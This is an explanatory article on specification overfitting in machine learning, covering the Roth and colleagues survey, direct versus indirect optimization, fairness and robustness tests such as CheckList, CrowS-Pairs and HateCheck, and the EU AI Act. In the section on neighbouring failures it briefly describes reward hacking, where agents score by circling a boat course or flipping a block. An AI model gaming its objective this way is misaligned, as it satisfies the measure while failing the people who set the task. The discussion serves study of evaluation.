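# Direct and indirect methods for improving machine learning systems on a specification

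## Requirements, specification metrics and specification overfitting

Developers train a machine learning system on examples of a task and usually judge it on similar examples held out of training. The score on those held-out examples, most often accuracy, is the task metric, and it covers only part of what people want. A classifier that sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative can be highly accurate and still change its prediction when the waiter in the review has a different name. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) warned that held-out accuracy often overestimates how well language systems perform. When a team responsible for a commercial sentiment classifier tried their more targeted tests, it found new bugs in a model it had already tested extensively.

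People also want machine learning systems to have further properties, such as fairness or robustness, which means that a system keeps working on inputs unlike its training data. Such a property is called a requirement. Nobody can observe a requirement directly, so developers need a specification, which is a measurable stand-in for it. A system's score on the specification is the specification metric. Developers can then change the system to improve that metric (direct optimization), change it to improve a related property and expect the metric to improve too (indirect optimization), or only measure the metric.

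The choice matters because a system can improve on its specification while getting worse at other things people wanted from it. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "specification overfitting" for this failure. The survey sorts methods by how directly they target the metric, but it does not compare how often each kind fails in this way.

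### From a requirement to something measurable

The distinction between requirements and specifications comes from software engineering. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, placed requirements in the environment, the part of the world where people will use a machine and judge its effects. A specification concerns only the events and states that the machine and the environment share. Passengers want the lift to come to their floor and stop there. The control computer has no direct access to the car's position; it can switch a motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. Bridging the two takes a set of assertions about how the environment behaves in any case. Jackson wrote the relation as

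E, S ⊢ R

where E stands for the environment assertions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. From E and S together, with no further knowledge of the environment, one must be able to deduce R.

Much depends on E. In Jackson's lift, the sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car rises another 8 inches after its motor stops. A controller that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on therefore stops the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If the brake wears and the car travels 12 inches instead, the software still satisfies its specification, but the car stops 3.75 inches above the floor.

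In machine learning the relation is even looser. A high score on a fairness test is evidence that a system is fair, not proof, and the strength of the evidence depends on the test. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes the problem in terms from the social sciences. Fairness, like socioeconomic status or teacher effectiveness, is a construct, an abstraction that researchers have to infer from observable properties they believe are related to it. The inference requires a measurement model, and every measurement model relies on assumptions.

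Their clearest example comes from American health care, where some programmes offer extra help to patients with complex conditions. Developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest care needs, but many of their models predicted future care costs instead. This works only if costs track needs, which they don't when patients have unequal access to care. Black and white patients with comparable past needs had very different past costs. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the patients selected for the programmes were Black. More accurate cost predictions would not have helped, because the mistake was using costs to measure needs.

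To find such faults, Jacobs and Wallach recommend checks that social scientists already use. One is to measure the same thing twice. A model that rated New York teachers by changes in their students' test scores gave a teacher with more than 26 years of experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, and it is hard to believe that his teaching had changed that much. Other checks concern validity, or whether the measure captures the right thing. A developer can check whether it covers all of the construct, whether it agrees with other sound measures, and whether it picks up something unrelated. Agreement between measures can mislead, though. Two scores for the risk of reoffending that both count arrests in place of crimes will probably agree, even though both include false arrests and miss crimes that led to no arrest. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework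 to language models that grade the output of other systems.

People also disagree about what fairness is. American courts use a score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Angwin and colleagues showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, the company behind it, answered that a high-risk rating carried the same probability of reoffending in both groups. Researchers then proved that a system like COMPAS cannot treat the groups equally on both measures when they reoffend at different rates. A perfect score on one specification can therefore rule out a perfect score on another, however good the training method. Jacobs and Wallach see the disagreement over COMPAS as a dispute about values conducted in mathematics.

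A specification can fail to match the requirement even before anyone optimizes for it. Developers compare coding agents on the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, where each task's tests come from the change that originally fixed the problem. Some of these tests check details that the task description never mentions, so a correct fix written another way fails. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models rate every task for this fault, and both models flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in Pro. The top 30 submissions to Verified solved on average 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. The flagged tasks may also be harder for other reasons, so bad tests may not explain the whole gap.

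### Examples and formulas

Roth and colleagues distinguish specifications by how they encode a property. An example-based specification is a set of inputs with expected outputs. CheckList, the testing method of Ribeiro and colleagues, includes an invariance test. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) defines this as a test in which testers change an input without changing its correct label, and the prediction should stay the same. For example, testers might swap the name in a restaurant review.

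A metric-based specification needs no extra examples, because a formula applied to the system's predictions encodes the property. Demographic parity, a common fairness measure, compares how often a system gives the favourable answer to members of two groups:

gap = | P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) |

Here Ŷ = 1 is the favourable prediction and A is a person's group. If a lender's model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from the other, the gap is 15 percentage points. The formula does not include who would have repaid the loan, so someone who thinks repayment matters to fairness will want a different one.

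In this literature, to "improve a specification" means to raise a system's score on it, not to rewrite the specification. Repairing the faulty tests in SWE-bench, for example, would not count, because it would change the measure without changing any coding agent.

### The definition

Specification overfitting occurs, on the definition of Roth and colleagues, when an attempt to optimize a specification metric raises that metric and lowers the task metric or another specification metric. Write s for the optimized specification metric, t for the task metric and s′ for any other specification metric, all scored so that higher is better, and Δ for the change that the optimization brings about. Then the condition is

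Δs > 0, and either Δt < 0 or Δs′ < 0 for at least one s′.

The condition does not include the requirement itself. Roth and colleagues also describe the phenomenon more loosely, as harm to the underlying requirement, but nobody can observe that harm directly, so in practice other metrics have to serve as proxies for it. The definition also sets no minimum loss. A developer who gives up half a point of accuracy for a large gain in fairness has met the condition, but may have been right to make that trade.

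A similar, older idea is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops measuring well when people make it their target. This is hard to dispute but not very informative, because a developer cannot learn from it how far they can optimise a measure, or whether aiming at a related property is any safer.

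The law gives developers a reason to optimize specification metrics. The European Union's AI Act states its requirements broadly and leaves the detail largely to technical standards, and regulators presume that a system that meets the standards also meets the corresponding requirements. Roth and colleagues find two unstated assumptions in this arrangement. The first is that every requirement has a metric that measures it accurately. The second is that adapting a system to meet the standards will not harm its overall performance, which is false when specification overfitting occurs.

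### A name-swap test, worked through

In a hypothetical example, a company wants its restaurant review classifier to give verdicts that don't depend on the names of the people mentioned. Its testers take 500 reviews, swap the name in each, and count how often the verdict stays the same. The original classifier gives the same verdict for 92% of the pairs. The developers then optimize for this test and, in the extreme case, end up with a model that answers "positive" to everything.

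| Measure | Original classifier | Always "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict unchanged when the name changes | 92% | 100% |
| Verdict unchanged when the city changes | 94% | 100% |
| Accuracy on 1,000 held-out reviews (600 positive, 400 negative) | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy on the 400 negative reviews alone | 87% | 0% |
| Verdict changes when praise becomes complaint | 85% | 0% |

A company that published only the first row would report a perfect result. Adding the second row would make the report look more thorough but would reveal nothing, because a constant answer passes every test that requires an unchanged verdict. The two arrest-based risk scores have the same problem. A second measure helps only if it can fail where the first one passes. The last row is such a measure, which CheckList calls a directional expectation test, in which testers change the input so that the correct label also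 changes.

The 30-point fall in accuracy reveals the problem here, but only because 40% of the reviews are negative. Suppose the held-out set had 950 positive reviews and 50 negative ones. With the same success rate on each kind, the original classifier would score about 92%, while the model that always answers "positive" would score 95%. Both the specification metric and accuracy would have risen, even though accuracy on the negative reviews alone would still be zero. Roth and colleagues note more generally that an average can stay level while a system improves a little on common cases and gets much worse on rare ones. In their view, reporting a single specification metric next to a single task metric is no check for overfitting at all.

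### Neighbouring failures

A model overfits in the ordinary sense when it learns noise in its training data, so its error is low on those examples and high on new ones. The classifier that always answers "positive" does not overfit in this sense, because it does equally badly on old and new reviews with the same mix of labels.

A wrong main objective is a fault in how the designers set the task. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a boat-racing game that rewarded an agent for hitting green blocks along the track, which made circling and hitting the same blocks forever the best policy. In specification overfitting, the main objective can be sound, and the harm comes from optimizing something added to it.

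Underspecification is the lack of a needed constraint. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied models that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in ways those data do not reflect. Adding specifications is one remedy, but it can also cause specification overfitting.

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, is behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one case that Krakovna and colleagues describe, designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, but the agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Reward hacking describes how a system gets its score, while specification overfitting describes what happens to several scores, and one event can be both.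 "Over-optimization" is a broader term, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses for any case in which a training metric no longer matches the evaluations that people care about. Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026), in *The Specification Paradox*, use "specification overfitting" differently, for AI-generated code that meets its written specification but does not solve the intended problem.

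Specification overfitting is most easily confused with a gain that does not transfer. In the reviews example, suppose that the developers train on swapped copies that use the same twenty names as the test. The classifier now passes on 99% of the pairs with those names but still on 92% of pairs with any other names, and its accuracy stays at 90%. Nothing has got worse, but the classifier has improved less than the test result suggests. The developers cannot detect this from the task metric, but they can with a held-out specification, which in this case is a list of names that they used neither in training nor in choosing between models.

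Many papers call both outcomes overfitting. For example, *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) discusses under "benchmark overfitting" both changes that raise a score without improving performance on other tasks and changes that harm that performance. As a precedent, it cites the 2025 benchmark IFBench, which showed that models trained on a small set of program-verifiable instructions generalized poorly to new instructions. The gain did not transfer, but this would count as specification overfitting only if a score had also fallen.

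## How the literature classifies the methods

Roth and colleagues give a rule for each of their three classes of method: no optimization, direct optimization and indirect optimization.

### The three classes

In the class called "no optimization", researchers compare systems or settings on the specification metric but design none of them to raise it. The survey's example is CheckList, in which Ribeiro and colleagues catalogue the failures of several language systems without proposing to train on the results. A comparison can still affect which system people use, though not how it was built, as when a company tests five classifiers and buys the one least sensitive to names. Picking the best of several hundred training runs by the same score would select much more strongly for a high score, but the survey's rules do not separate the two cases.

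A method is direct when it targets the specification metric itself. Developers may add a term for the metric to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. They may also train on examples that follow the same logic as the tests or come from the same pool. For example, in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019), Liu, Schwartz and Smith gave language systems extra training on examples from challenge sets, which test for particular weaknesses.

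Two further rules widen the class of direct methods. Direct changes to a system's behaviour count even without training, so a prompt with worked examples like those in the test is direct. The survey cites Levy, Bogin and Berant's *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization* (2023) for this. A method is also direct if its designers took the idea from the specific way researchers measure a property, even if it relies on assumptions and approximations.

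An indirect method also aims at something besides the main task, but it targets a property that developers believe is related to the requirement, not the metric that measures it. The standard example is regularization, an addition to training that discourages certain kinds of model. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks Using Jacobian Regularization*, penalized image classifiers whose outputs change quickly as the input changes. They measured robustness by how much an image must change to fool the classifier. Roth and colleagues call the method indirect because the exact penalty does not follow from the formula for that metric.

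### The classes applied to the name-swap test

In the restaurant review example, the company is not optimizing if it only reports how often the verdict stays the same or uses that figure to choose between two suppliers.

For direct optimization, the developers could add copies of the training reviews with other names in them and keep the original labels. If the classifier is a language model, they could put a few such pairs in its prompt. Or they could change the loss:

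L = L_task + λ × average of | p(x) − p(x′) |

Here p(x) is the probability the classifier gives to "positive" for a review x, x′ is the same review with the name changed, and λ sets how much the difference counts relative to the main task.

To optimize indirectly, the developers could penalize the classifier for reacting strongly to any small change in the input, or train it on reviews from more cities and cuisines in the hope that it will rely less on names. Neither method uses a swapped pair. The developers would run the name-swap test afterwards to see whether the method had helped.

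Whether a method is direct or indirect also depends on the metric. Training on swapped names is direct if the company's metric is the name-swap test. If the company instead compares accuracy on reviews of Italian and Vietnamese restaurants, the same training is indirect, because it assumes that names are linked to the accuracy gap.

A method's classification can even depend on what the developers were thinking. Suppose they replace every name with the word "someone" before the classifier reads the review. If the software finds all the names, the classifier will pass every pair. Under the rule about where an idea came from, the method is direct if the developers had the test in mind and arguably indirect if they only reasoned that names should not matter, although the code is identical.

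### How the survey chose its papers

Roth and colleagues published the survey in *Artificial Intelligence Review* in December 2024, but their sample ends in mid-2023. They ran 52 keyword searches of DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and limited them to 17 major conferences and journals. Most of the searches paired a word stem such as "improv" or "evaluat" with one such as "fair" or "robust". Two rounds of searching, in December 2022 and August 2023, found 1,172 papers published since 2018. After reading the abstracts, the team judged that 442 of the papers proposed a way to evaluate or improve a specification.

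That was too many to analyse closely, so the team took the five most cited papers for each year in each of three areas (language, vision and everything else). Some papers covered two areas and some years had fewer than five candidates, so this gave 79 papers. The team then removed five papers that turned out not to fit, which left 74.

All 74 papers measure a specification, and 62 also try to improve one. Of those 62, 26 use only direct methods, 27 use only indirect methods and nine use both. Indirect methods are probably more common in the literature than in this sample, which has proportionally fewer vision papers and more fairness papers than the 442 relevant papers. Vision papers mostly use indirect methods and fairness papers mostly use direct ones, as the count by field below shows. Areas other than language and vision make up 12% of the 442 papers but 31% of the sample (23 of 74),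 and 18 of those 23 papers are about fairness.

Because the sample was chosen by citations, it may understate how often either kind of method fails. A paper that introduces a successful method is likely to attract more citations than one that reports a failure.

### How the papers check for overfitting

The survey also grades each paper on whether its evaluation could reveal specification overfitting. Papers with at most one specification metric and one task metric get the lowest grade, which is for having no overfitting analysis. Papers that report at least two specification metrics have a cross-specification analysis. The second metric may measure the same requirement differently, such as by testing resistance to another attack, or it may measure a different requirement.

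The third grade, task performance analysis, is for papers that report more than the average task score, such as accuracy on the group of cases the system handles worst, or results on another dataset for the same task. A comprehensive analysis combines this with a cross-specification analysis.

| Grade | All 74 papers | The 62 that try to improve a specification |
|---|---|---|
| No overfitting analysis | 26 | 16 |
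| Cross-specification analysis only | 42 | 40 |
| Task performance analysis only | 4 | 4 |
| Comprehensive analysis | 2 | 2 |

The survey's introduction mentions 48 papers that study how an attempted improvement affects other metrics. Two of these, CheckList and the hate speech test suite *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021), do not attempt any improvement, so the right figure is 46.

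The second grade is easy to earn, so the number of papers with a useful check could be well below 46 out of 62. In the reviews example, the name-swap and city-swap tests together would earn it, although the model that always answers "positive" passes both. Some of the 40 papers surely chose metrics that can disagree, as when one paper tests language systems on both negation and misleading word overlap, but the grade does not show which papers did so.

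### Strategies by field

Roth and colleagues publish their codes for every paper but do not count how many papers in each field use each strategy. The table below is a new count from those codes. The fairness row includes every paper with a fairness specification, whatever its data, and the other rows group the remaining papers by the kind of data they use.

| Papers that try to improve a specification | Direct only | Indirect only | Both | Total | No overfitting analysis |
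|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 12 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 9 |
| Vision | 2 | 18 | 3 | 23 | 3 |
| Vision and language | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Language | 11 | 2 | 4 | 17 | 3 |
| Graphs and reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 26 | 27 | 9 | 62 | 16 |
| No overfitting analysis | 10 | 4 | 2 | 16 | |

The totals agree with the published ones, but two entries are odd. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a robustness benchmark, is coded as direct optimization but not marked as trying to improve anything. *SizeShiftReg* (Buffelli, Lió and Vandin, 2022) is marked as trying to improve something but has no strategy code, though its subtitle describes it as a regularization method. Counting the second instead of the first would give 25 direct and 28 indirect papers, which is not a substantive change. The survey also lists a paper on gender bias in language models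 under capabilities, not fairness. That paper is indirect, so moving it to fairness would make the fairness row slightly less uniform.

Nearly all fairness papers use direct methods, while almost every vision paper is about robustness and uses indirect methods. This may be partly because researchers specify the two requirements differently. A fairness measure is usually a formula over the system's predictions, and developers can put a version of it into the loss. Robustness tests mostly consist of altered examples. Across the whole sample, 13 of the 17 papers that specify the requirement with a formula use only direct methods, compared with 13 of the 45 that specify it with test examples. This can't be the full explanation, because language researchers also test with examples but mostly use direct methods.

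A developer cannot use these figures to determine which strategy overfits more. The most basic reason is that the survey records whether a paper includes a test for damage, but not the result. A paper that reported a severe loss on a second metric would get the same code as one that reported no loss.

Rereading the 62 papers for their results would not solve the problem, because strategy and field are closely tied. Twenty-three of the 27 indirect papers use images, alone or with text, but only two of the 26 direct papers do. If direct methods turned out to do more damage, the cause could be directness or something about fairness, since some fairness metrics, like those in the COMPAS dispute, conflict however one trains the system.

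Overfitting analysis is also less common in the direct papers. Ten of the 26 (38%) have none, compared with four of the 27 indirect papers (15%), so a reader would more often miss damage from direct methods. Most of that difference comes from the fairness papers too. Outside fairness, three of 14 direct papers and three of 26 indirect papers have no overfitting analysis, too few to support any conclusion about direct methods in general.

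### Before, during or after training

Fairness researchers have a division of their own, based on when the developer intervenes. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training itself, and post-processing adjusts the output of a finished model. This cuts across the division into direct and indirect methods. The lender from the earlier example, whose model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, could use either kind of method at any stage:

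| Stage | Direct, if the metric is the gap in approval rates | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Reweight past loan decisions until both groups have the same approval rate in the training data | Collect fuller records on the group with less data |
| In-processing | Add the gap to the loss | Penalize models that rely heavily on any single feature |
| Post-processing | Lower the second group's cut-off until the model approves 60% of it | Adjust each group's scores to match its actual repayment rates |

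The stage at which a method intervenes mostly determines what access a developer needs. A lender that buys a finished model can change the cut-off but not the loss. Directness concerns what the developer is aiming at, and the lower cut-off shows how much the two classifications can differ. It is the last and simplest intervention in the table, and it completely closes the gap for the applicants used to set it, whether or not the extra borrowers can repay.

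Even when two methods are equally direct, the stage at which they are applied can matter. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net Benefit, Calibration, Threshold Selection, and Training Objectives for Algorithmic Fairness in Healthcare*, compared in-processing with post-processing for models that predict heart disease, and advised against in-processing. Roth and colleagues code both as direct, so their scheme does not capture this difference.

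### Borderline codings

The coding of the heart disease paper is also hard to reconcile with the survey's own rule. Roth and colleagues take the paper's specification metric to be equalized odds, which requires a model to have the same true and false positive rates in every group. The in-processing methods penalized poor performance on the worst-served group, and a model can improve on that measure while its error rates remain unequal. On a strict reading, the penalty targets a related property and is therefore indirect. The survey calls it a direct attempt to optimize fairness, but fairness is the requirement and equalized odds is the metric. If the coders read other fairness papers the same way, the survey may overstate how uniformly the field uses direct methods.

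Adversarial training is similarly hard to classify. For each training example, the developer searches for a small change that maximizes the model's error, then trains the model on the changed example with its original label. A common test of robustness runs the same kind of search on new examples and measures how often the model still answers correctly. Because the training is designed around the same kind of search as the test, it should count as direct.

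The survey gives different codes to papers with "adversarial training" in their titles. It codes *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2019) as direct and *CAT: Customized Adversarial Training for Improved Robustness* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2022) as indirect. It codes *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) as both.

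There may be good reasons for this. A team might train against one attack and test against another, or start with adversarial training and add an indirect method. But the survey does not give its reasons for each paper. Three of its five authors analysed the papers, and they report no figure for how often they agreed.

Papers that train on machine-written questions show the same split. Gan and Ng, in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing* (2019), built a paraphrase generator and used it both to test and to improve systems. The survey reasonably codes this method as direct. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), trained on question and answer pairs from a language model. The survey codes this method as indirect, even though it describes the test examples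 as model-generated too.

### A category or a distance?

Some of these inconsistencies probably come from the scheme itself. In the survey's text, an indirect method targets a property assumed to be related to the specification. In the guide to its codes, a direct method optimizes the specification metric "(or a proxy)". A proxy is also a property assumed to be related to the metric, so a method could fit both descriptions.

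If the direct class excluded methods that use proxies, almost no methods would be left in it. The name-swap metric counts changed verdicts, and a tiny adjustment to a model usually changes no verdict, so ordinary training can't use the count to tell which adjustments help. This is why the loss shown earlier uses probabilities instead. However, that loss can penalize a pair that passes the test more than one that fails. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.55 to 0.45 when the name changes, the verdict flips (with a cut-off of 0.5) and the penalty is 0.10. If it falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the verdict stays the same and the penalty is 0.35. Training may therefore focus most on pairs that already pass the test.

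An indirect method can be closely tied to its metric. Suppose an image classifier's score for the correct answer leads the next best by 2 points, and the lead can shrink by at most 4 points for each unit of change to the image. Fooling the classifier then takes a change of at least half a unit. If a penalty on sensitivity halves that rate, it takes at least one unit. The robustness metric may not rise by the same amount, and the gain disappears if training also halves the lead. But arithmetic still links the penalty to the metric, whereas no similar calculation shows that reviews from more cities will make a classifier ignore names.

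It seems better to treat directness as a distance from the metric, at least in the middle of the range. For the name-swap test, the developers could train on the following, from nearest to furthest:

1. the 500 test pairs themselves
2. new reviews with the same twenty names swapped
3. new reviews with other names swapped
4. reviews with the city or the dish swapped
5. a wider range of ordinary reviews

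Under the survey's rules, the first three methods are direct and the last is indirect. The fourth could be classified as either, since it shares the test's logic (changing a detail should not change the verdict) but none of its content. Methods within the direct class also differ greatly. Training on the test pairs can raise the score through memorization, but training on other names raises it only if the classifier learns something that applies to names it has not seen.

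Even this list is a simplification, because it ranks only the training data. A penalty in the loss has its own distance, which depends on how closely its formula follows the metric, and there is no obvious way to put both distances on one scale. Distance also does not measure how much training the developers did. A fair test of whether directness causes overfitting would have to vary the distance on a single task while keeping the amount of training and the held-out specifications the same.

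## The case for measuring without optimizing

On one view, developers should use a specification metric only to diagnose a system and never to train it, because training on the test cases makes the score weaker evidence of how the system handles other cases. The restaurant review classifier gave both reviews the same verdict in 92% of 500 name-swapped pairs. If the testers drew those pairs at random, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500), or about 1.2 percentage points, so the pass rate on all such pairs probably lies between 89.6% and 94.4%. Once the developers train on the 500 pairs, this calculation no longer holds. A new score of 99% could mean that the classifier ignores names or that it has memorized the pairs.

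Roth and colleagues attribute the view to the papers that introduced CheckList and the social bias test CrowS-Pairs, but the recommendations in those papers are milder.

### What the test designers recommend

CheckList makes a good case for diagnosis. BERT, a language model trained to classify film reviews, was right on 91.5% of the validation sentences with a negation. Ribeiro and colleagues then gave it simple sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", and it failed on 85% of them.

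Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. Three commercial classifiers correctly rated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the classifiers are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". They still support fixing the faults that tests reveal. The Microsoft team that tried CheckList planned to fix, in its next model, the bugs it had found, and the paper presents this as a sign that the method is useful.

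Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, came closer to a ban. They paid crowdworkers to write pairs of sentences that differ only in the words identifying a group, with one sentence more stereotyped than the other. The 1,508 pairs cover nine kinds of bias, including race, religion and age. The metric is for masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words. A tester hides the words that the two sentences share, one at a time, and adds up the log-probabilities the model gives them:

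score(S) = Σ log P(uᵢ | all the other words in S)

Here the uᵢ are the shared words of sentence S. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence scores higher, so the ideal is 50%. The three models tested scored between 60.5% and 67%.

Nangia and colleagues argue that nobody should train a language model to predict these sentences, because that would defeat the data's purpose of measuring bias. They also warn that people could use a good score to claim, falsely, that a model has no bias. A model could score exactly 50% by strongly preferring the stereotype in half the pairs and the reverse in the other half. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that short, isolated sentences miss biases that depend on context.

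Some of the pairs are also flawed, and annotators who rechecked a sample of 100 judged only 80 to be valid. One pair describes a rider, named DeShawn in one sentence and Hunter in the other, whose horse rears as he looks at members of the Ku Klux Klan. A model that assigns a higher probability to the sentence with DeShawn may have learned whom the Klan threatens, and Nangia and colleagues doubt that this is a bias anyone should remove. A few such pairs matter little when comparing models, but training on the metric would push a model to change its predictions on them too.

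Even so, the ban covers only one kind of training. The same paper suggests that researchers might reduce bias directly by minimizing a metric like this one, though it cautions that a dataset this size may be too small for the improvement to generalize. The survey is stricter than the paper when it says the data are for measuring bias and not for reducing it.

HateCheck is more permissive still. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues drew on earlier research and on interviews with staff at 16 organizations that work on online hate. They wrote 29 tests, 18 with hateful texts and 11 with harmless texts that resemble them. Around the end of 2020 they ran the tests on four systems, including two commercial ones, Perspective and SiftNinja:

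| Texts | Perspective, correct | SiftNinja, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threats (hateful) | 100% | 4.5% |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" (not hateful) | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it (not hateful) | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| All hateful texts | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All non-hateful texts | 48.2% | 86.6% |

SiftNinja scored 96% on negated hate, where none of the other systems reached 13%, because it labelled nearly everything as harmless. A classifier that always answers "positive" passes the name-swap test for much the same reason. Röttger and colleagues therefore say that a good result shows only that a system lacks a particular weakness, and they regard any broader claim as misuse. HateCheck is also limited to seven groups and to English text with no surrounding conversation.

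They nevertheless suggest that developers collect or write training examples that resemble the tests their system failed, which is direct optimization under the survey's rules. They caution only that the new data might introduce unforeseen biases.

### Leaving known faults in place

The obvious objection to only measuring is that it doesn't fix a system's faults. A platform that relied on Perspective might have removed posts defending Muslims, and knowing about the fault would not have restored them.

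In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) built separate datasets for measuring and training to try to get the benefits of both. Their test set, HatemojiCheck, has 3,930 short texts, most with emoji. A model that did well on hateful text recognized only 33% of hateful sentences in which an emoji stood for the targeted group.

For the training set, ten annotators who had not worked on the test set spent three weekly rounds writing emoji sentences to fool the current model. They also wrote a variant of each sentence with the opposite label, to stop the model from learning that a particular emoji always signals hate. After each round, the team retrained the model on everything collected so far. The three rounds produced 5,912 examples.

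| Accuracy on | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatemojiCheck | 77.9% | 87.9% | 86.7% | 87.1% |
| Test examples from the three emoji rounds | 58.5% | 75.7% | 75.9% | 74.4% |
| Hateful and harmless text from earlier rounds | 82.8% | 82.3% | 82.4% | 82.7% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the first round, with about 2,000 examples. The half-point loss on ordinary text technically meets the definition of specification overfitting, but it is small enough to be due to chance and had almost disappeared by the third round.

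The results on individual tests were less even. The retrained models did worse on hateful sentences that end in a friendly emoji. The old model had done well on these because it ignored the emoji, so some of the passes lost in retraining had been accidental. After the first round, the model still flagged more than half of plain sentences such as "My new manager is a woman".

This is a good answer to the objection, although the separation was not complete. The same team designed both datasets, so any kind of emoji hate that it overlooked could be missing from both. After each round, the team also used test examples from the annotation rounds to choose between two model designs and four training settings. The last two rows of the table therefore come from data that helped select the models. HatemojiCheck was not part of the selection rule, so the first row is the best evidence of the three.

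### Choosing the best system is also optimization

A second objection is that developers who never train on a metric can still optimize it by choosing the system that scores highest. Suppose a company trains many review classifiers, all with a true pass rate of 92% on name swaps. On a test with 500 pairs, some will score higher by luck. If their errors are independent, the best of five will score a little over 93% on average, and the best of 300 about 95%. Best-of-n selection, which uses a scorer to pick one of n answers from a language model, carries the same risk.

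When a test is small, choosing even among a few systems by their scores can be meaningless. HateCheck has only 30 cases on harmless words that double as slurs, and three of the four systems tested got 19, 20 and 21 of them right.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often selection backfires. Hyperparameters are settings that developers fix before training, such as the size of a model. To choose them, developers usually train a model with each of many configurations and keep the one with the lowest error on validation data. Overtuning occurs when the final choice does worse on new data than a configuration that was in the lead earlier in the search. The relative measure is

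relative overtuning = (E_final − E_best) / (E_first − E_best)

where E is the error on new data, E_first belongs to the starting configuration, and E_best is the lowest error of any configuration that led at some point. Suppose the error starts at 20%, an early leader has 15%, and the final choice has 17%. The search has then thrown away two of the five points it could have gained, so relative overtuning is 0.4. Above 1, which the paper calls severe, the developer would have done better not to search at all.

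Schneider and colleagues reanalysed runs from seven published studies. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and 70% had an overtuning value below 0.1, but about 10% showed severe overtuning. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the runs had some and over 15% had severe overtuning.

These shares exclude the roughly 38.5% of runs in which the search improved the error on new data by less than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1), because dividing by a gain near zero gives meaningless values. The excluded runs could include more failures, since a search that never beat its starting configuration on new data may have ended with a worse one.

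In a closer analysis of 14,400 runs, longer searches made overtuning more likely, though the effect levelled off. Larger datasets and repeated cross-validation made overtuning rarer and milder. In repeated cross-validation, developers hold out each part of the data in turn, then repeat the process after dividing the data differently.

These findings concern error on the main task, so the percentages may not apply to specification metrics. The mechanism should still apply, because any score from a limited number of cases depends partly on chance. Overtuning is also a narrower failure than specification overfitting, since it is measured on one metric and does not show whether choosing by that metric worsens another.

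The objection succeeds against the strict view, because there is little reason to compute a score if developers may not even use it to choose between systems. A more practical rule is to use some specification metrics for training and selection and to keep at least one that is used for neither.

### When the law sets the measure

A company that sells an AI system may not be able to only measure it. If the system falls short of a legal requirement, the company has to change it or keep it off the market. Roth and colleagues examine how this works under the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024.

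The EU AI Act places most of its requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission asks standardization organizations to write harmonised standards and publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. A system that meets such a standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means it is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirement until someone shows that it doesn't. If no standards emerge, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" instead.

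The Act's assumption that every requirement has an accurate metric is doubtful for robustness. Article 15 requires robustness, but Roth and colleagues point out that policymakers do not agree on what it means, how to measure it, or how much is enough. The law makes some allowance for imperfect measures, because meeting a standard that covers only part of a requirement does not give a full presumption of conformity, and a provider may have to meet several standards.

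The Act also assumes that meeting a standard does no harm, but it gives no guidance on how to improve a system that falls short and does not require providers to check what else their changes did. Suppose a standard required a system to keep its verdict in 95% of cases when testers change an irrelevant detail. A provider whose system scored 92% could pass by repairing the fault, by training on the test's own changes, or by training 300 versions and submitting the one that scored best by chance. Article 15 also requires accuracy, which should rule out a system that always gives the same answer, but average accuracy can stay high even when a system gets worse on rare cases.

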